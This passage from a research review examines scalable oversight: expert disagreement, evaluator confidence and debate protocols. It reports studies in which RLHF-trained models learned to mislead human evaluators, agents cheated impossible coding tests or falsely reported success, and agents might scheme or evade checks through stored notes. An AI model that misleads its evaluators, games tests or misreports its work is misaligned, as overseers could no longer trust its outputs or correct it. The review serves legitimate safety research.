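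The winning score was also not the one Lail had planned to test. The planned score, which estimates how much one more label would reduce the squared error, removed 12.7 units, and its lead over entropy could be noise. Lail acknowledges that a decisive test needs densely labelled items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge, and reports that no public dataset has both.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

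Specialists can disagree as much as crowd workers do, even when lives are at stake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

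Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor, and the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The lowest was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains the AI system's limits and when to seek professional help. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on this factor, including 96% of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

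Raters disagreed most about the most dangerous content. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for responses about ADHD. It was also larger for severe cases than for mild or moderate ones.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies, which no better rubric could reconcile. The interviews support this, but the rubric probably contributed. It required a "clear role statement" for a 4 and listed a missing disclaimer under 2, so the strict scores follow its wording closely. Scoring the disclaimer and the referral separately might have produced more agreement. Jafari and colleagues also cite the strict psychiatrist's high scores for harm as a sign of consistent strictness, although a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable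 harm. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that such disagreement can occur but not how common it is.

Averaging the scores would hide the dispute. A 4 and a 2 for boundaries average to 3, the rubric's score for a slightly too directive response with a partial disclaimer, but neither psychiatrist had described the response that way.

Jafari and colleagues recommend escalating items on which experts disagree, whereas Lail would save expert labels for items on which the judge is ignorant. These recommendations apply to different decisions. Once a developer knows that psychiatrists are evenly divided over a reply to a suicidal user, another opinion adds little information. But someone still has to choose the standard the system should follow, and a person may need to handle the conversation in the meantime. More context could sometimes reduce the disagreement,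 since the psychiatrists said that the right reply depends on the user's age and support from others, neither of which they could see.

### When the experts agree and are wrong

Lail's model defines error as distance from the expert pool, so it can't detect a mistake the whole pool makes. Suppose the judge predicts 60% "yes" with a trust of 5, and 95 experts then all say "yes". Total uncertainty falls from 0.97 to 0.14 bits, and ignorance falls to less than 0.01 bits. These figures are the same whether "yes" is right or wrong. The pool's opinion may settle a question such as whether a message sounds polite, but it doesn't determine whether advice will keep someone safe.

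Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. If their three psychiatrists had agreed about the suicide responses, that would have shown that they shared a standard, but not that the standard protects patients. Jafari and colleagues also warn that longer training could have made the psychiatrists agree by conforming. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, similarly warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias.

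Some researchers therefore don't treat expert labels as the truth, and instead test whether an AI judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) takes this approach, even though its three experts mostly agreed. But a judge can pass this test by always giving the most common answer. Suppose each expert independently gives that answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two experts then agree on 68% of questions, while the judge agrees with each expert on 80%. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports two AI judges that agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.59 and 0.55 with the experts, who scored 0.48 with each other. The evaluation rightly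 interprets this as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it.

AI judges often make the same errors, and so do language models answering questions with an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

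Agreement can guarantee correctness only if wrong answers are spread out. According to *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), if no wrong answer ever receives more than 1/*L* of all the wrong answers, then any answer with more than 1/*L* of all answers must be right. With *L* = 3, 34% agreement would be enough. But a judge often has only two possible verdicts, such as "correct" and "incorrect", so all wrong verdicts are the same. *L* is then 1, and even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right.

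Detecting an error that all the experts share requires evidence other than their opinions. A biopsy can show that radiologists who agreed about a scan were wrong. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response." Outcomes such as whether the user sought treatment and recovered could provide this evidence, but they may take months or years to appear, and the developer may never learn of them.

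## Whether human evaluators know what they cannot assess

When a developer cannot check a verdict against an outcome, they can still ask human evaluators how sure they are. Ansh's suggestion to train a reward model only on comparisons where the rater was confident helps only if confident raters are right more often than hesitant ones. A rater may be confident because they already know the answer, or because the model's answer convinced them. There is better evidence that confidence indicates accuracy in the first case than in the second.

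### Confidence after training on human approval

Early studies of misleading AI mostly used models that researchers had deliberately prompted or trained to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and measured how well people judged a model's output before and after this training.

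In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

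Wen and colleagues used rewards that imitated human approval. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on such tests. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they approved the output on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

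| | Evaluation error before → after | Wrong outputs approved before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. This was not due to carelessness, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The imperfect reward therefore caused the problem, which resembles the selection effect in reward models, where training favours whatever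 the supervisor overrates.

Evaluators also stated their confidence that each output was correct, in steps of 25%. After training, they approved more wrong answers to passage questions with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, approvals increased mainly at 75% confidence. A developer who kept only the fully confident approvals would therefore have accepted more wrong answers to passage questions after training.

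These confidence results are preliminary, and the payments encouraged evaluators to overstate their confidence. At full confidence, a verdict on a program earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence, it earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong. An evaluator who thought a verdict 60% likely to be right could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the stated figures as true probabilities for this reason. But the payments were the same for outputs from before and after training, so they do not explain the increase.

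The model's internal activations did not provide a better signal. A probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, was little better than guessing on the model trained with human feedback. A similar probe had earlier detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 0.993.

### Confidence before and after talking to a model

The evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument about a long passage, and they had no outside sources. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that recorded how people's confidence changed as they gathered information.

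In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability for each option, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then stated new probabilities. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

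Participants were right slightly more often when they were more confident at the start. Before the conversation, they were right on 55% of all questions and on 60% of those where they claimed to be doing more than guessing. After the conversation they were right on 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

On average, the conversations raised the odds that participants gave to the model's original answer by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would have moved to 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong. The difference could help to rank verdicts by reliability, but a person who is 69% sure of a wrong answer will still approve it.

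Participants reached the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations and found 40 in which the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had itself supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. The more successful method also depends on the model contradicting itself, which a more capable or deceptive model may not do.

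Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but their overall improvement was not significantly greater. Their stated probabilities were also worse, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the other half (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that participants who hadn't read both arguments trusted the model more, and this usually helped them because the model was usually right. So, as with AI judges, good calibration doesn't show that a person's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

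### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people more time and access to evidence. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's reasoned answer and stated another. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools and stated a final probability. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

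The research questions did not help. Freelancers who received them answered 73% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned a bonus for each correct answer and had slightly different instructions. The quality of the research questions may partly explain why they did not help, since experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

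More worryingly, freelancers in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened despite a bonus for correct answers. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so their final confidence was still somewhat informative. But a developer who treated a confident verdict as safe because someone had spent 20 minutes checking it would be relying on a process that also made wrong answers more convincing.

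Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A freelancer who finds support for one claim in the model's answer may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the error is elsewhere. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show how much the answer contributed, because everyone in the randomised comparison saw it before searching. A question that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead someone who searches the web without seeing its answer.

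Ten other people answered the questions using web searches alone and averaged 73% correct, about the same as those who had seen GPT-4's answer. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the wider spread would be expected if seeing the model's answer leads both good and bad researchers to adopt it. Developers deciding which evaluators to trust may learn more from their scores on questions with known answers, collected before they see any AI output, than from their stated confidence.

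### Knowing an answer and checking one

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with worse results on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

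This suggests that participants did well by answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepting the model's answer, without having to evaluate its arguments. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more errors. The reanalysis found no such pattern on QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages, where people using the model had also outperformed the model alone.

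If the explanation is right, it is some evidence that human confidence is informative, because the strategy works only if people recognise what they know. But the strategy helps only when people know things that the model doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives an accuracy of 40%. A model is right on 70% of the questions, both among those the person knows and among the rest. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers on the others, they will be right on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. Once a newer model also knows everything the person knows, the strategy adds nothing, even if the person still judges their own knowledge very well.

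Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whom Recchia and colleagues cite, reviewed 106 experiments and found a similar dependence. People and an AI system together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. Scalable oversight mostly concerns tasks where the AI system is better.

### Ruling out an option

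A specialist may know something useful about a question without knowing its answer. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such statements to measure a model's accuracy. The specialists don't have to see the model's answer, so a persuasive argument can't influence them.

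Each question has *K* possible answers, and each falls in a different specialist's field. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the right answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the developer has the true label; if not, the developer can rule out one answer. Because the choice of specialist is random, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones.

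Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *p* the share of these questions on which the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out. If the model is right, it can't have chosen that option. If it is wrong, it chose one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

$$p = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad A = 1-(K-1)\,p$$

With ten options and *p* = 5%, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 55%. Yin and colleagues write the same estimate in terms of *q*, the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option. Their formula, (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), also gives 9 × 0.95 − 8 = 55%. The formula holds even if the model's errors are spread unevenly over the wrong options, because the specialist is chosen at random.

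This measures average accuracy but is only a weak signal of whether a single answer is reliable. In the example, the model chooses the ruled-out option on 5% of the questions, and those answers are certainly wrong. On the other 95%, the chance that the model is right rises only from 55% to 0.55/0.95, or about 58%.

### The cost of weaker labels

The formula multiplies *p* by *K* − 1, which also multiplies the random error in *p*. To match the precision of a given number of true labels, a developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many ruled-out options. This is about 3.2 times as many with four options and 90% accuracy, and about 15.5 times as many with ten options and 55% accuracy.

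The occasional yes is therefore valuable. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions with ten options each, and asks one specialist per question about a single option. About 100 specialists say yes, which gives the true label, and 900 say no, which rules out an option. If the model's accuracy is 55%, estimating it from the 100 true labels gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, and estimating it from the 900 ruled-out options gives 6.5. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, which reduces the standard error to 4.0.

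The developer could also ask specialists about the same question in turn until the right answer is clear. This takes an average of 5.4 consultations per question, so 1,000 consultations would provide about 185 true labels and a standard error of 3.7 points. Ruled-out options therefore save no consultations in this example, though they would be slightly more efficient if the model's accuracy were above about 83%. They are more useful when the developer can't reach every specialist, or when specialists can rule out their own field but can't confirm an answer within it.

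### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues ran their experiments without specialists. They took benchmarks with known answers and ruled out wrong options at random. The table shows the estimated accuracy of two small OpenAI models, averaged over three runs, with the average standard error in brackets. MedQA contains medical exam questions and GPQA graduate-level science questions. The samples contained 300 labels of each kind, or 120 for GPQA. The last column combines the true labels with *K* − 1 times as many ruled-out options.

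| Benchmark (options) | All true labels | Sample of true labels | As many ruled-out options | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA (4) | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA (4) | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |
| MATH (5) | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) |

The ruled-out options gave roughly accurate estimates, but with much larger errors. On MMLU-Pro, adding 2,700 of them to 300 true labels reduced the standard error only from 2.4 to 1.8 points.

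The method did worst where there were many options and the model was weak, as in sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On a set of 496 reports, the accuracy estimated from ruled-out options alone was 10.8% (standard error 16.5 points), compared with 19.4% from true labels. On an extended set of 3,269 reports, it was 26.6% (standard error 5.9 points), compared with 21.7%. With so many options, the estimate can be negative. If the model happened to choose the ruled-out industry for 7% of reports, the formula would give 1 − 15 × 0.07 = −5%.

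Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to design AI workflows, which combine several calls to a language model. Two automatic search methods generated workflows and scored them on 88 to 120 questions. The resulting workflows did better than hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. The comparison somewhat favours the searches, because Yin and colleagues tried both the raw avoidance rate *q* and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever did better.

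The choice of score appeared to matter. With one search method, the final workflow answered 47.2% of GPQA questions correctly when the search used the raw rate and 42.4% when it used the corrected accuracy. On medical abstracts, the raw rate did worse, at 61.6% against 67.8%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the noise that the correction adds, but the correction enlarges real differences between workflows by the same factor, so it can't change which of two workflows scores higher on the same labels. The gaps must therefore come from how the search responds to the size of the scores, or from chance.

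### When specialists misjudge where their field ends

The method assumes that specialists recognise every case in their field and claim no cases outside it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real answers may be biased or uncertain and that fields may overlap. They point to existing methods for learning from such labels but don't test them in their paper. We can calculate how large the errors could be in the earlier example, which has ten fields and a model that is right 55% of the time.

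If each specialist overlooks a tenth of the cases in their own field, some specialists will rule out the right answer, and the model will appear wrong when it gives that answer. The estimate from ruled-out options then falls from 55% to 50%.

Claiming too many cases does more damage. Only one consultation in ten reaches the right specialist, so even a low rate of false claims produces many false labels. If specialists wrongly claim 5% of the cases outside their field, 4.5% of all consultations end in a false yes and 10% in a true one, so almost a third of the supposedly true labels are wrong. If the model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its measured accuracy on these labels falls to 39%.

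A developer might notice this because 14.5% of consultations end in a yes, when with ten fields only 10% should. But overlooked cases reduce the number of yeses, so the two kinds of mistake can partly cancel out in the percentage.

Both mistakes make the model look worse than it is, but discarding honest "I can't tell" replies can make it look better. A dermatologist can easily rule out a skin disease as the cause of chest pain, while a gastroenterologist may be unable to rule out a stomach problem. Suppose the model's errors always fall in two fields close to the right one, and the specialists in those fields answer "I can't tell" half the time. If the developer discards these replies, the remaining specialists mostly rule out options far from the right one, which the model would never choose. The share *p* falls from 5% to 2.8%, and the estimated accuracy rises from 55% to 75%.

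Training a model on this estimate could widen the gap, even if the model persuaded no one. It would be rewarded for choosing answers in fields whose specialists seldom rule anything out, whether or not those answers were right.

Specialists therefore still have to know the limits of their knowledge, but this is easier to test than a general feeling of confidence. A developer can give them old cases with known answers and count how many they overlook, wrongly claim or leave undecided. The results may not carry over to new kinds of cases, and specialists may disagree about where a field ends, as the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good response should contain.

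The method also requires a list of possible answers that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, when an online service fails, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether it is at fault. But if the fault arises only when two components interact, each engineer can truthfully rule out their own, and the list does not include the right answer.

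## Debate protocols for human errors in unknown places

A developer can assume that only a few human verdicts are wrong but that nobody can tell which, and accept a claim only if the case for it would hold whichever few were wrong. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have proposed this for debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person answers the small questions that decide their dispute.

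### Breaking a claim into small questions

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system, the proponent, supports a claim with several smaller claims. The other, the challenger, picks a smaller claim that it considers false. The proponent then defends that claim in the same way, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer, so the person never has to follow the whole argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that even complex tasks may need very few human judgements.

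Debate works only if the challenger can find the flaw. Barnes (2020) pointed out that a dishonest proponent can produce an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. If one step in 100 is wrong and the challenger can't tell which, picking a step at random exposes the flaw 1% of the time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the challenger instead assigns a probability to every step, and the proponent must then claim that one of these probabilities is too high or too low.

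*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the challenger win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. If the proponent says that 66 papers do, but the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be incorrect or not support it. Checking one of the 66 at random would find such a paper about a quarter of the time. If the proponent says that only 50 papers do, one bad paper could make the claim false, and a random check would then find it only 2% of the time. The challenger can reject this second argument as too fragile without checking any papers.

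Debate's advantage over checking everything grows when each smaller claim has to be broken down again. With five levels, each as sturdy as the first argument, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (1/4⁵) chance of exposing a false claim. About 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it, whereas checking everything would take about 9.5 billion (99⁵) questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assumptions about how human judgement works.

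The proofs for these debate protocols treat the person's answer to each small question as correct by definition. If the person has a misconception about one of those questions, an honest challenger can lead the debate to the exact step that is wrong and still lose.

### Surviving any small set of errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving and Hilton, AISI, 2025) starts from the problem that asking more people can correct random errors but not a shared misconception. When people share a misconception, the argument has to rely on other questions.

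Irving assumes that the human errors are rare, without assuming anything about where they are:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(\text{the human answers } x \text{ wrongly}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here μ is a distribution over questions and ε is a small fraction, such as 1%. The assumption doesn't require the errors to be independent. Other methods would have to handle errors in known places.

He then adds a rule to the debate that lets the challenger choose a set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, the challenger may replace the human's answer with any answer. The proponent therefore wins only if its argument would survive every set the challenger could choose.

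This protects against false claims because the challenger can select exactly the questions the human gets wrong and fill in the right answers. The false claim then fails as if the human had made no mistakes. The argument assumes that the challenger has unlimited computing power and so can identify the errors. A real challenger can reject only the errors it can recognise, and Irving says it is unclear how much of the result holds under that limit.

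The rule also makes some true claims impossible to defend. Suppose a claim is true if at least five of nine questions have the answer "yes", each question makes up 1% of μ, and ε is 3%. If the human answers "yes" to seven, the challenger can change three of those answers, which leaves four and defeats the claim even though it is true. With eight, five would remain and the claim would survive. If every step of an argument is necessary, changing one answer defeats the claim, so the proponent needs several independent lines of support.

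In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) require similar robustness of computations that a single AI system carries out using human answers. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of those answers never changes the result. To achieve this, they suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Both methods could fail to correct a misconception that the people answering share.

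### A frozen copy of the challenger

The challenger's set could contain too many questions to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of the challenger's internal state after it has seen the claim but before the debate begins. To check whether a question is in the set, anyone can ask the copy and then restore it to its saved state. Each answer then depends only on the question, so the copy can't adapt its rejections to the course of the debate.

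Before the debate, the developer draws questions from μ and counts how many the copy rejects. This requires no human labels because only the copy has to answer. If the copy rejects 1% of questions, the developer could estimate that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points from a sample of 10,000. During the debate, the challenger may overwrite the human's answer only where the copy rejects the question. Both debaters continue from the saved state, so they can anticipate what the copy will reject.

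*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states for a related purpose, checking one AI system's work without relying on an honest opponent. The system commits to the human answers that its computation would use. If the computation is ε-robust and the result is false, more than a fraction ε of those answers must differ from what a human would say. With ε at 1%, about 300 random checks would probably find such a difference. The verifier restores the system to the same state before each question, so its reply to one question can't depend on the others.

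This protection fails if the system can store notes outside the saved state. With such notes, the frozen copy in a debate could also reject few questions during the sampling test and many afterwards. In a proof of concept, Guan and colleagues used an image classifier in place of human judgement. Their verifier consulted it only about 76 times to check computations that used it up to 67 million times. The experiment didn't test how people's errors affect the method.

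The frozen copy also has to decide in advance how to treat questions that may arise much later. Irving suggests building it up gradually as the debate proceeds, but he doesn't know how to do this, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. His post reports no experiments. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open research problems, says that recent experiments with human debaters have left out even cross-examination, an earlier debate rule that also uses saved states. Such rules are hard to test with people because researchers can't restore a person to an earlier mental state.

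### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Irving identifies the distribution μ as the main difficulty in his proposal. It could describe the questions people ordinarily meet or the questions trained debaters ask them, and these may be very different. Suppose people misjudge a certain kind of question about probability, which makes up 1% of ordinary questions. A dishonest proponent could learn to build its arguments around such questions until they make up 40% of the questions in debates. A density-ratio bound of 40 or more would allow this. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make a debate safe.

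The choice of distribution also determines what the challenger may reject. If ε is 1% of debate questions, the human's answers are still wrong on at least 39% of them after the challenger's corrections. Raising ε to 40% would cover all the errors, but a claim decided by majority vote would then need support from more than 90% of the answers.

If ε is instead 1% of ordinary questions, the challenger can reject the whole set of errors, however often they come up in debates. But it can also reject any other set that makes up no more than 1% of ordinary questions. If the debate is about an unusual subject, such a set could include every question in the debate.

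Wei Dai, commenting on the post, raises this objection with an analogy. If the claim is that a particular computer program will eventually stop, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of those one could ask about all programs. A challenger that chooses its set after seeing the claim could therefore overwrite the answers to all of them, and the proponent would lose even if the claim were true.

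Irving's reply to Dai doesn't address this objection. One possible answer is to measure ε over the questions in debates about this claim, so the challenger couldn't reject them all. That requires the much stronger assumption that people rarely err on questions about this subject. Another possible answer is to make the challenger choose its set before it sees the claim, but it might then use up its allowance on other subjects and leave the errors relevant to this one in place. The objection is therefore serious, although it threatens the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, because a protocol that rejects nearly everything approves few false claims.

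### How large to make ε

Dai also objects that no experiment can measure ε where there are no true answers to compare the human's answers with. Irving's first reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which provide an estimate of ε if μ is known. At least the debate distribution is available, since a developer can run the trained debaters and record their questions. But further training can change these questions, and the larger team may share the individual's misconceptions.

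His second reply is to set ε as high as the protocol can tolerate. A developer would raise it until debate stopped making progress on the intended task, then lower it slightly. Irving says that this option "isn't amazing", because the resulting value doesn't depend on how often people are wrong. If progress stops at 2% and people err on 5% of questions, the protocol is unsafe and the procedure would not reveal it.

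Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too simple a model of human mistakes. People err more often when tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a chosen direction. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise treat biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Irving's model can treat a misleading wording as a different question from a neutral one, but then debaters can move the human into the error set just by changing the wording.

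*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) give opposing impressions of how well people resist such influence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes human mistakes in its guarantees by bounding how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone still has to measure the person's reliability to set these bounds for each application.

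### When human judgement is systematically flawed

All of these protocols rely on small questions that people usually answer correctly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, describes work in which such questions may be scarce. It examines a plan to have AI agents automate research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each generation of agents would help assess the next by estimating the probability that it is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research are scheming.

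Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Recognising a bus in a photograph is a fuzzy task, because it is hard to state exactly what makes an answer right, but people recognise buses reliably. Deciding what an honesty test on today's agent implies about a more capable one is also fuzzy, and there is much less reason to trust people's judgement on that.

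Their evidence that human judgement can fail in this way comes from the history of science. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although nobody had good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. This example shows that a whole field of experts can be wrong for decades, but it doesn't show how often alignment researchers are wrong now.

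Physicists could correct the mistake because experiments eventually exposed it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, argues that alignment has no comparable test that is safe. A developer can measure a trading agent's skill by its profits, first with virtual money and then real money. The equivalent test of a dangerous system would be to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

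How serious this is depends on how much we can learn about stronger systems by testing weaker ones. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, evidence from one may apply to the next, and people may find errors while the agents are still too weak to do great harm. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that the plan rests on this hope. They base their claim that alignment can't rely on trial and error on how much is at stake, and neither side can yet settle the question by experiment.

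### Why reviewers might miss the errors

People make mistakes in research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why automation would make undetected ones more common. The evidence for these reasons varies.

The best-supported reason to expect errors that reviewers miss is optimisation pressure. Training agents on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are ones they miss. Wen and colleagues found this effect with short answers and small programs, but research tasks may give reviewers more chances to notice a problem.

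Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who noticed the name could easily change it, but models may pick up subtler clues that a human wouldn't check. The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

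A third reason is that safety arguments for very capable systems might depend on concepts that people can't understand, in which case people couldn't find errors in the arguments. This is a prediction about future research, and there is no example so far.

Finally, agents that share weights, training data and training methods may make the same errors, in which case one agent's review of another's work would add little. AI judges have repeated each other's confident mistakes in rating tasks, which is some evidence for this, though not from alignment research. The paper adds that agents can produce research faster than people can review it, which leaves people less time for each result.

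Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that agents can misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. They don't show that reviewers would be fooled, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Their central claim, that automated research could contain more undetected errors than human research, is therefore plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

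### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone sees the papers. A safe agent always produces a reassuring result, while a scheming one does so in a third of the studies. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case even a scheming agent always produces reassuring results. The chance of scheming is then

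$$\frac{0.8\times(1/3)^{10}+0.2}{0.8\times(1/3)^{10}+0.2+1}\approx 17\%$$

or about one in six. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would leave this figure almost unchanged.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two studies use the same method. Others may come from the agents' common training or the human reviewers' shared biases. The connections between studies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

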